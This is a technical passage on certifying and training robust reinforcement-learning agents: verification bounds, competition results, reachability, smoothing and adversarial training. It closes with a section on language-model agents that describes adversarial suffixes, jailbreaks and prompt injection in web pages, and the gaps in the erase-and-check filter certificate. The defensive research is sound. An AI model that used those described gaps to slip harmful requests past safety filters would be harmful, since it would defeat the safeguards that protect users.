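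A linear program that uses all the valid lines at once can give tighter bounds than a single pair of lines per unit, but it takes much longer. Everett, Lütjens and How note in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a method with one pair of lines per unit can check a small network that reads handwritten digits in less than 200 milliseconds per image. That is fast enough for some robots to use while moving.

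### Branch and bound

To finish the proof for the drone, we can combine linear bounds with splitting. For x below zero, both units are inactive and the thrust is 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit is active and its output is exactly x. The second unit's input now runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, so its lower line has slope 1/2, and

f(x) ≤ x − 2 × (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.5

One split has given the exact answer, but interval bounds don't reach it even after a further split at x = 0.5 leaves no unit undecided. Between 0.5 and 1, they still combine the first unit's highest output with the second's lowest, so the bound stays at 1.

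Branch and bound automates this procedure:

1. Compute a bound over the whole set. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, split the set, either by cutting an input's range or by treating an undecided unit as active in one piece and inactive in the other.
3. Compute a bound for each piece and discard the pieces where it proves the property.
4. Split the remaining pieces again, until none are left or one of them yields a counterexample.

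If splitting continues until every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on each piece, and a linear program can check the property there. The method therefore always reaches an answer for a ReLU network in principle, though it may need exponentially many pieces. Tighter bounds let the verifier discard large pieces early.

The competition shows how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses similar bounds inside a branch-and-bound search. The table lists how many properties each tool proved.

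| Task | Parameters in the network | Bounds only | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 54 | 139 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 161 | 418 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 0 | 127 |

Splitting barely helps for malware, but it more than doubles the number of proofs for ACAS Xu. The zero for photographs is partly by design, because the test excludes images that basic linear bounds could verify. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so some of the difference may come from hardware.

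### The scale of verification in 2026

An instance in the competition consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances, with an average time limit of about 141 seconds, and most teams chose a machine with one 24 GB graphics processor. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later there were eleven teams and 24 benchmarks.

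A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it, some of which let only a single pixel change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, where every pixel could change by 1/255 of its range. A small network can be hard to verify if the perturbation set leaves many units undecided, or if the network contains operations that straight lines approximate badly. The 94% also depends on what people submitted. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of 60 instances that their proposer had picked to cover a wide range of difficulty.

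A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108 instances settled and no recorded errors. But the organisers can catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. This may be a real advance, but the proposers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, so the test had little chance of exposing a mistake. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

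Rounding is a further problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the network on the drone rounds every intermediate result. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, the exact and rounded results can fall on different sides. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that can be checked independently.

### Choosing an action by its worst case

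A verifier can show that the drone's chosen action is sensitive to small errors in its observation, but not what the drone should do. An image classifier can attach a warning to its answer, but an agent has to act at every step. CARRL, a method from Everett and colleagues, uses the verifier's bounds to choose the action.

CARRL starts from a trained deep Q-network, which estimates each action's Q-value, the return the agent will get if it takes that action now and behaves as trained afterwards. The agent's observation may differ from the true state by up to ε, so the true state lies in a ball of radius ε around the observation. At each step, CARRL computes a linear lower bound on every action's Q-value over that ball and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

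Suppose a drone detects an obstacle slightly to the left of its path. At the observed position, the network assigns a Q-value of 10 to flying straight and 8 to swerving, so an ordinary agent flies straight. Over all the positions the obstacle might really have, the bounds run from 2 to 11 for flying straight and from 6 to 9 for swerving. CARRL swerves because that action has the higher lower bound. No action has a Q-value above 11 and swerving has at least 6, so the drone loses at most 5 in Q-value by not knowing the obstacle's true position.

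The radius can differ between parts of an observation, which is useful for a robot whose inputs may include positions, angles and joint torques on different scales. The Q-values include what the network has learned about how things move, such as whether a pedestrian tends to step aside, so the method isn't the same as treating the obstacle as larger.

Everett and colleagues tested the method on simulated pedestrian avoidance, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the video game Pong, and found that it made the trained agents more robust to noise and adversarial observations. The certificate bounds only the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong, so it doesn't guarantee these measured improvements. If the network overestimates the return from swerving throughout the ball, the lower bound is too high. The Q-value also assumes that the agent follows its trained policy afterward,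 and the certificate doesn't account for adversarial changes to later observations.

### From one step to an episode

Certificates for single steps together certify a whole episode if the environment is deterministic and the designer has certified the agent's action at every state it passes through on an undisturbed run. A permitted error can't change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state as it would without the error. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the return equals the nominal return.

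If even one step lacks a certificate, the agent may take more than one action at that step, and the designer has to follow every resulting path. If 20 steps each leave two possible actions, there are about a million paths to check.

When actions are continuous, almost any error changes them slightly, so we need to track a region of possible states, which is called reachability analysis. The tool bounds the network's output over the current region, passes the region and those bounds through a model of the environment to get the next region, and repeats. Each region has to contain every state the agent could be in, so any looseness in one step's bounds carries into the next step.

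Take the delivery drone in its narrow street again, with walls 1.2 metres from the centre line. This time it starts within 1 metre of the line, and at each step it moves back by only half of its measured distance. The measurement may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, with a new error each time. The network computes the correction with two units, as −½ ReLU(z) + ½ ReLU(−z), where z is the reading. If the drone is within w metres of the line, its largest possible distance after one more step is:

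- exactly: 0.5w + 0.1
- with linear bounds: 0.75w + 0.15
- with intervals: 1.5w + 0.1

Applying these rules repeatedly gives the following distances in metres:

| Steps | Exact | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 8.91 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 69.00 |

Interval bounds ignore how the drone's correction depends on its position, so they allow for a drone that is 1 metre to the right and steers further right. The interval bound passes the wall at the first step and keeps growing. The linear bounds are about three times too wide after ten steps, but they prove that the drone never hits a wall.

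The first row is enough for that proof. The linear bounds show that a drone within 1 metre of the line is within 0.9 metres one step later, so it can never leave the 1-metre band. A region with this property is called forward invariant. Proving invariance requires analysing only one step, so slack doesn't accumulate, but the designer first has to find a suitable region. One of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve, uses this idea for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the dynamics and the policy into a single network so that ordinary verifiers can check the property. Three tools settled all twelve instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

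### Closed-loop tools in practice

Reachability tools have their own annual comparison. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools applied to twelve control tasks. In most of the tasks, the perturbation set is a region of starting states, and the tool must show that the system stays safe or reaches its goal from any of them. The controllers have at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

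| Task | Controller | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Docking a spacecraft | 2 layers of 256 units | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting region |

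The slower proof for the quadrotor split the starting region into 1,024 pieces. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only with the region shrunk by a factor of 100 in each of six dimensions, to a trillionth of its original volume. For the spacecraft, simulations looked stable, but the region that the tool CORA computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach could prove safety with the range of starting velocities halved.

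Frequent control steps also make certification harder, because each one loosens the bounds. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a 10-second run. CORA's proof for this task covers a starting region only 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume.

A controller's training can affect verification time more than its size does. In a navigation task with two controllers of the same size, CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the one with standard training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states.

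A certificate that holds under one model of the controller's timing may also not hold under another. Three of the tools model the controller as acting at fixed intervals and holding its output in between, and all three proved that a simple pendulum controller meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously. Under that model the same controller fails, and Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run in which it does.

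Recent progress on these tasks has been in speed. The tools could settle essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025, but JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Smoothing a policy with noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to each observation before passing it to the policy, and it doesn't require analysing the network. Because the noise already moves the observation around, a small shift by an adversary can't change the agent's average behaviour much. The method works for a network of any size, but the guarantee applies to the noisy agent and depends on the quality of the statistical estimates of its behaviour.

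Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and p is the probability of some event, such as success, at the original observation. If an adversary shifts the observation by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the probability is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, a shift of 0.1 can lower the probability to 0.78, and a shift of 0.2 to 0.61.

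In 2021 Fan Wu and coauthors used smoothing to certify single actions. Their agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The choice can't change if the shift is smaller than

(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, this radius is 0.084. But the agent has to estimate the averages from samples. With two actions and 1,000 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence reduces the radius to 0.054. Each decision then takes 1,000 evaluations of the network, and the 1% chance of error applies to each step separately. To extend the guarantee from single steps to an episode, Wu and coauthors also search the paths that become possible wherever an action's radius is too small.

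Aounon Kumar and coauthors, also in 2021, certified the return of a whole episode directly. They treat all the noise in an episode as one long random vector. The adversary has a single budget for the episode:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ ε

where δₜ is the shift at step t. The adversary can choose each shift after seeing how the episode has gone so far, which the standard proof for images doesn't allow. Kumar and coauthors proved that the formula with Φ still holds, where p is now the probability that the total reward reaches a chosen threshold.

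To estimate p, the designer runs complete episodes with noise and no adversary. If all 1,000 episodes reach the threshold, then p is at least 0.995 with 99% confidence. The noisy agent will therefore reach the threshold at least half the time against any adversary with a budget of up to 2.6σ. Ten thousand successful episodes extend this only to 3.3σ, so the number of episodes needed grows quickly with the radius.

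The shared budget is the main weakness for long tasks. Allowing an error of 0.2 metres at each of 100 steps requires a total budget of 0.2 × √100 = 2 metres. With noise of σ = 0.2 metres, that is 10σ, far more than any practical number of episodes could certify. Increasing the noise to about 0.8 metres would bring the budget within 2.6σ, but the drone may be unable to fly between the walls with readings that noisy.

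## Training an agent against the set

Verification measures a network without changing it. If a trained policy has a poor worst case, or the available bounds are too loose to prove anything about it, the designer has to train it differently. The usual approach, adversarial training, turns the max-min problem into a loop:

1. Run the current policy while an adversary perturbs the environment within the set.
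2. Adjust the adversary so that the policy's return falls.
3. Adjust the policy so that its return against that adversary rises.
4. Repeat until neither side improves much.

Step 2 approximates the exact minimum over the set. With a neural-network policy, this step is an attack that searches for harmful perturbations by gradient steps or trial and error. A high return at the end of training therefore shows only that the policy withstands the perturbations this attack found.

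Training can even make the worst case worse. Suppose that wind can push the delivery drone up to 1 metre to either side each second, and that the walls are again 1.2 metres from the centre line. A drone that steers back by its measured distance from the line never strays more than 1 metre. But suppose the adversary has so far learned only to push right. The drone learns to steer an extra metre to the left, which cancels the push and gives it a perfect training score. A gust to the left would then carry it 2 metres left, into the wall. In the next round the adversary finds that gust, the drone learns to steer right instead, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

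### Adversaries that learn to push

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made this loop popular for simulated robots. Their adversary is a second neural network that applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as a walker's feet. Its reward is the negative of the robot's, so the objective is

max over μ of [ min over ν of R(μ, ν) ]

where μ is the robot's policy and ν the adversary's. The two networks take turns, with one fixed while the other learns. The radius is the largest force available to the adversary. The hope is that a robot that withstands well-chosen forces will also cope with errors in the simulator, since extra friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion.

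When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and reported that theirs performed better than ordinarily trained ones when masses and friction changed. With no disturbance, their best policy scored 5,854 on a walking task, against 5,418 for ordinary training, but 3,590 on a hopping task, against 3,614. They warned that a policy can overfit to a fixed adversary, and that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

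Later work tried to fix both problems. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) found that new adversaries could exploit a policy trained against a single one, while policies trained against a population held up. With two adversaries pushing in opposite directions, the drone would gain nothing by leaning. Adding adversaries doesn't automatically help, though. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) updates only the few most damaging members of its group. When it updated every member, the policy did badly even against the worst adversary it had trained with.

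*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) discourages excessive force by having the adversary maximise the ratio of the controller's total cost to the total squared force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. The adversary therefore looks for well-timed pushes rather than large ones.

Lee and Lee compared seven training methods, with 20 runs of each. On a cart balancing two linked poles under a constant force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of episodes with their controller and in 54% to 100% with the five main alternatives. Their controller's average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for Pinto and colleagues' method. Training with random forces helped too, but less. The new method had no advantage on an easier task with a single pole. With two poles, it did significantly worse than a method that perturbs actions when the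 upper pole was heaviest and the lower one lightest. They state that the ratio gives no formal guarantee. The test forces were constant rather than chosen to do harm, so the results don't measure the worst case.

### Penalising changes in behaviour

For errors in what the agent observes, the loop in its simplest form can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues attacked an agent's observations in half of its training steps and found that it barely learned the task. Their alternative leaves the training episodes alone and adds a penalty to the usual objective:

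maximise [ usual objective − κ Σ over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ]

B(s) is again the set of permitted observations in state s, D measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between s and ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Their bound justifies the penalty because it limits the loss from false observations in terms of the largest such difference.

Finding the inner maximum still requires a search. Both the difference and its gradient are zero when ŝ = s, so a plain gradient search that starts from the true state never moves. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or replace it with a bound from a relaxation of the network. The table gives average rewards without an attack before the slash and under the strongest of five attacks after it.

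| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Attacks in half of the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Penalty, noisy gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Penalty, relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty helped on all three robots, often without lowering reward in undisturbed runs. But even the better version lost more than half of its reward on Hopper under attack.

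### Training on a bound

The last row of the table uses a different kind of method, because its relaxation gives an upper bound on the true maximum. Lowering this bound during training therefore lowers the proven limit on how much the policy can change.

The same idea applies to the value of a state. Suppose that bounds on the network show that every permitted observation in state s leads to some action in a list A(s). Then the solution of

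w(s) = min over a in A(s) of [ expected reward + γ × expected w(s′) ]

is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return from s. It may be too low, because the list can include actions that no permitted observation triggers. If flying straight is worth 10, swerving 8 and an emergency stop 2, the bound is 2 until training makes the network predictable enough to rule out the stop, and then it rises to 8. Training to raise w therefore improves the certificate directly. With a large state space, though, another network has to estimate w, and the estimate may be wrong.

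Training on bounds also favours weights that give tight bounds, which training on attacks can't do. Take a network with two identical units that outputs 3 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The output is always between 0 and 1, but interval bounds allow anything from −2 to 3. A network with one unit and a weight of 1 computes the same function and has exact bounds. Both networks have the same loss under attack, but a loss based on the bounds favours the second.

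In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the video game Pong, an agent trained with a gradient search kept a perfect score of 21 under attacks that could change every pixel by 1/255 of its range, but the verifier couldn't certify any of its actions. Training on the relaxation doesn't always protect against attacks better than the gradient search does. With a different learning algorithm, it raised the reward under attack on a pole-balancing task to 1,000, compared with 423 for the search and 92 for ordinary training, but it did worse than the search on Humanoid.

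### Training on whole sets of inputs

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass the whole set of possible observations through the network at every training step. They represent this set as a zonotope, which contains every point that can be reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of vectors, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. The output is another zonotope that contains every action the agent might take.

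Training then has two aims, to move the centre of this set towards better actions and to shrink the set around it. For the critic, the network that estimates returns, the loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) × ln(diameter)

where c is the centre of the set of estimates, y the target, ε the radius of the observation errors and η the weight on robustness. The policy's update likewise combines the usual gradient at the centre with a penalty on the diameter of the action set.

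Restricting an agent to a smaller set of actions usually makes it slower. If a drone steers back towards a line by a fraction k of its measured distance, and the measurement can be off by up to 0.2 metres, the possible corrections at a given position span 0.4k metres. Reducing k shrinks this set, but the drone then takes longer to return. Starting 1 metre away, it is certain to be within 0.3 metres of the line after one step if k = 1, three steps if k = 0.5 and eight if k = 0.25. In simulations by Wendl and colleagues, a quadrotor also reached its target height more slowly after the more cautious version of their training.

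They tested the method on small control tasks, using policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. It allowed verification for observation errors up to nine times larger than other training methods did. Agents trained against specific attacks did well against those attacks, but their certified worst-case return was no better than after ordinary training. Some of these agents may still be more robust than ordinarily trained ones, since a loose bound can hide an improvement, but unproven robustness doesn't help a designer who needs a certificate.

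Three tools besides CORA also verified the set-trained navigation agent, and two of them had failed to verify the ordinarily trained one. The benefit for this agent is therefore not limited to CORA, which is developed by the same researchers as the training method and also uses zonotopes. In the three tasks timed, training took less than twice as long as ordinary training when only the action set was penalised, and four to five times as long when sets were also passed through the critic.

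For small controllers, this is a real advance on the 2020 penalty, but the finished agent still needs to be verified. Existing tools can't yet verify whole episodes for robots such as Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues could only report results under attack for those.

### Averaging over the set

Domain randomisation has no adversary. The simulator draws a new environment for each episode, with a different mass or friction for instance, and the policy learns to maximise its average return:

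max over π of [ average over P drawn from U of R(π, P) ]

Suppose one policy earns 10 with nine out of ten parcel weights but drops the heaviest parcel, earning 0, while a slower policy earns 8 with every weight. If all the weights are equally likely, domain randomisation selects the first policy because its average is 9, and the max-min rule selects the second because its worst return is 8 rather than 0. The first may well be the right choice for a courier who can tolerate losing a parcel. But its training score averages the heaviest parcel's return with nine others, so the score alone doesn't show how the policy performs with that parcel.

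The method also needs a simulator with adjustable parameters and a good guess about which of them will vary. In Lee and Lee's single-pole task, training with random masses gave the lowest cost at the worst combination of masses, 11.8 compared with 19.4 for ordinary training. But it did worse than ordinary training under the largest sideways force, with a cost of 53.6 compared with 28.8.

### Moving the sampled next state

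A designer training on a real robot may not be able to change its mass and may not want to let an adversary push it. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for either by collecting data normally and altering it afterwards. Their perturbation set contains every transition model reachable from the nominal one by moving probability at an average transport cost of at most ε. The Wasserstein ball is a special case.

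Their main theorem turns the search for the worst model in this set into a search for a function g that moves each sampled next state ŝ′ to a new place:

min over p of E[V(s′)] = min over g of E[V(g(ŝ′))], where the average of d(ŝ′, g(ŝ′)) is at most ε

The s′ on the left comes from the altered model p, while the ŝ′ on the right comes from the nominal model. The function d gives the cost of a move. Each sample carries a share of the nominal probability, so moving the sample moves that share.

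The equation can fail if the nominal next state is certain. Suppose a drone always lands on its pad, worth 10, and the only other possible state is a pond 50 metres away, worth 0. With ε = 0.5 metres, the worst model puts 1% of the probability in the pond, for a value of 9.9. But g can send the pad to only one place, and the 50 metres to the pond far exceeds ε, so g leaves it where it is and the value is 10. Rules that could split a sample between two places would avoid the problem.

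In practice, a small neural network plays the part of g. It outputs a percentage change δ for each coordinate of a recorded move from s to ŝ′:

g = s + (ŝ′ − s)(1 + δ)

The agent then learns as follows:

1. Run the policy in the nominal environment and store each state, action, reward and next state.
2. Train the perturbation network to choose changes that lower the estimated value of the next state, within the radius.
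3. Compute the learning target r + γV(g), with the altered next state in place of the recorded one.
4. Update the value estimates and then the policy.

Suppose the drone flew from 2 metres to 3 metres along its route, and each metre is worth 4. Changing that step by −2% puts the next state at 2.98 metres and lowers its value from 12 to 11.92, but the drone's recorded path stays the same.

The radius in this version is an average over the stored data, so the network can make larger changes in states where they do more harm. For example, suppose the drone moves 1 metre in each of two states, and a metre is worth 1 in the first and 3 in the second. If the root-mean-square change is 2%, the most harmful changes are 0.9% in the first state and 2.7% in the second. Some states therefore get less protection than the stated radius suggests.

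Queeney and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks with a safety limit on a cost separate from the reward, such as the number of steps in which a robot breaks a constraint. They trained a second perturbation network to raise that cost, so the policy had to respect the limit in bad conditions too. After training with 2% perturbations, they changed physical parameters of the robots. The table gives rewards and costs relative to ordinary safe training.

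| Training | Tests within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Hostile actions 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Hostile actions 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation of the wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

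Hostile actions gave about the same safety at test time, but the robots faced them during training. On the four-legged robot, this led to the highest training cost of any method. Domain randomisation earned the most reward and was less safe, as expected from a method that optimises an average. It also trained on half of the test environments, and most of the benefit disappeared when it randomised a different parameter.

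The 87% was measured in tests and is not a certified guarantee. Some of the failures may come from environments outside the 2% set, and others from perturbations inside it that the network didn't find.

### Adapting the strength of the attack

All these methods need a radius, and one radius rarely suits every state. An error of 20 centimetres hardly matters in an open field but may be fatal on a narrow bridge. If the adversary uses a radius large enough to challenge the agent in the field, the agent may never get across the bridge during training, and so never learn what lies beyond it. A radius small enough to let it cross would teach it little about handling errors in the field.

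In January 2026, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed limiting the damage an attack can do instead of using one strength throughout. For each state and action, let Q_nominal be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable return against the strongest attack in the set. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve

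Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

At α = 1 the attack can't lower the achievable return, and at α = 0 anything in the set is allowed. Suppose that the best achievable returns at different strengths are:

| Strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8 |
| Bridge | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With α = 0.6, the return must be at least 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2 in the field and 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the bridge. The largest listed strength the adversary can use is 0.2 in the field and 0.05 on the bridge.

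The choice of α also affects which route the agent prefers. For the delivery robot, crossing the two bridges has a nominal value of 8.1 and a worst-case value of 4.9 at a radius of 0.2, while the detour is worth 6. If the attack does as much damage as it is allowed, crossing is worth 4.9 + 3.2α. The robot therefore crosses at α = 0.6, where crossing is worth 6.82, and takes the detour at α = 0.3, where crossing is worth 5.86. The ordinary max-min rule corresponds to α = 0. In a grid world with a large perturbation set, Schott and colleagues show that robust value iteration produces an agent that avoids the path to its goal, while their version with α = 0.3 produces one that reaches it.

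For larger problems, a network learns to estimate the return at each attack strength. The adversary considers 40 strengths and finds the largest one that meets the condition. It then draws the strength it uses from an exponential distribution, set so that the draw exceeds this limit only 1% of the time. The average strength is therefore only about a fifth of the limit, which makes training milder than α alone suggests.

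The experiments used one task, the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, with attacks on its observations and three training runs per setting. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and the best was 0.6 with a radius of 0.3. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and poorly at much higher or lower ones. Agents trained at random strengths coped with a wider range but performed less well. The adaptive method beat both across the strengths in the main comparison and also did better without an attack. Under other types of attack, some agents trained at a fixed strength were slightly ahead at that strength.

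This is promising evidence from a narrow test, and Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the dynamics to future work. The method also trains the agent against an attacker that holds back on the bridge, which a real attacker doesn't have to do. Training this way therefore doesn't establish robustness at the full radius in every state, and the designer still has to test or certify it.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

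Most failures do not show up in a single training curve, so it helps to plot three: the return without an adversary, the return against the training adversary, and, periodically, the return against a new adversary trained while the policy stays fixed.

- If the adversary is too weak, the first two curves lie close together from early on. They also do so when the policy really is robust, so the designer should compare the adversary with random perturbations of the same size and train new ones for longer, from several starting points. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary Walker2d agent scored 4,589 under one attack, almost the same as with none, and 914 under a stronger one.
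- If training is unstable, the returns swing up and down as the two sides take turns, or the undisturbed return collapses and stays low. To find out which problem it is, test each saved policy against all the saved adversaries. A policy that beats the latest adversary but loses to earlier ones is going in circles, and a population may help. If it loses to all of them, try a smaller force or fewer adversary updates, and repeat the run with several random seeds.
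- If the radius is so large that the agent stops acting, the curves look calm. The returns with and without an adversary meet at a low level and vary little between episodes. Compare that level with the score of a policy that does nothing. If they match, reduce the radius in steps until the agent starts to act again, and check whether any policy could do better at the original radius. If none can, the fault lies with the set.
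- If the policy is robust only to the attacks it knows, the first two curves can look ideal, and only the third gives a warning. Keep at least one kind of attack out of training altogether, including one that doesn't rely on the agent's own value estimates, since those may mislead the search. Where the network is small enough, run a verifier as well. The Pong agent with a perfect score and no certified actions would have passed every test except that one.

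## Perturbation sets for language-model agents

The perturbation set for the Pong agent is easy to define: every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. A language-model agent's input is text, including the user's request, web pages and the outputs of the tools it calls. Anyone who can edit one of those pages controls part of that input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

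Suppose an office agent's instructions include "Do not delete the backups". Changing one letter turns "not" into "now" and reverses the instruction. "Please leave every backup copy where it is" means the same as the original but shares few words with it. The set of all texts within one character edit of the original therefore includes the reversal but not the paraphrase. A guarantee that the agent behaves the same way across this set would be undesirable, because the agent should behave differently when "not" becomes "now".

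Adding numerical noise doesn't solve the problem because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, continuous noise isn't well defined on discrete text. Attackers trying to get past a model's safeguards also have little reason to keep their changes small or hard to notice, and may add more text than the original request contained.

### Sets defined by editing rules

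Researchers therefore define most text sets by what an attacker may do to the text:

- swap words for others on a fixed list of synonyms
- insert, delete or replace up to k characters
- add up to d tokens at the end (a suffix)
- insert up to d tokens elsewhere, in one block or scattered
- corrupt up to k′ of the k documents that a search returns

If each word of a 20-word film review has eight listed substitutes, the synonym set contains about 10¹⁹ reviews. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) certified models over sets of this kind with interval bounds, which cover all the combinations in one calculation. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) instead limited the number of changes, for example to at most three typos in a sentence. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*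 (2025) extended certificates to insertions and deletions, which change the length of the text. All four papers concern classifiers, and a synonym list that is harmless in a film review may be unsafe in a command, where replacing "archive" with the similar word "remove" changes the result.

The designer must also decide which part of the input may vary. The 2026 framework for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse) fixes the developer's instructions and lets only the user's query change. For an agent that browses the web, it may make more sense to trust the user's request and let the pages change.

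### Erase-and-check

A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can take 50,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁴, so no program can try them all. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cover the whole set with 21 checks. Their method, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter, which is a model that labels a text as harmful or safe:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
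2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder, then delete the last two, and so on up to 20.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 texts.

If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, erasing the same number of tokens leaves the original request. If the filter flags the original, the method also refuses the attacked version, whatever the added tokens were. The method only has to try each possible suffix length, and there are few of them.

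Less restricted attackers require more deletions. For a request of 100 tokens, the largest number of checks is:

| What the attacker may add | What to delete | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | Every block of 1 to 20 tokens | 2,211 |
| Up to 3 tokens in any positions | Every choice of 1, 2 or 3 tokens | 182,208 |

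The input in the last row has 103 tokens, and the total is the number of ways to delete none, one, two or three of them (1 + 103 + 5,253 + 176,851).

### What erase-and-check certifies

Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags prompt P and 0 if it doesn't, and let E(P) be the same for erase-and-check. Kumar and colleagues prove that for harmful prompts drawn from any collection, and any suffix α of at most d tokens,

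average of E(P + α) ≥ average of F(P)

The designer therefore only has to run the filter on ordinary harmful requests. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task, detected all 120 in its test. These are also the certified detection rates for attacks that insert tokens or add a suffix. Because DistilBERT was tested on only 120 requests, its true detection rate for similar requests could be as low as 97.5%, at 95% confidence.

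The certificate doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter misses in its plain form. It doesn't cover a reworded request either, because then no remainder matches the original. It also applies only to the filter's label, not to what the language model would write.

Erase-and-check protects against additions that disguise harmful text, which leaves a further gap for agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The addition is itself the harmful text, so deleting it leaves a harmless page that the filter rightly passes. The filter still has to recognise the injected instructions themselves.

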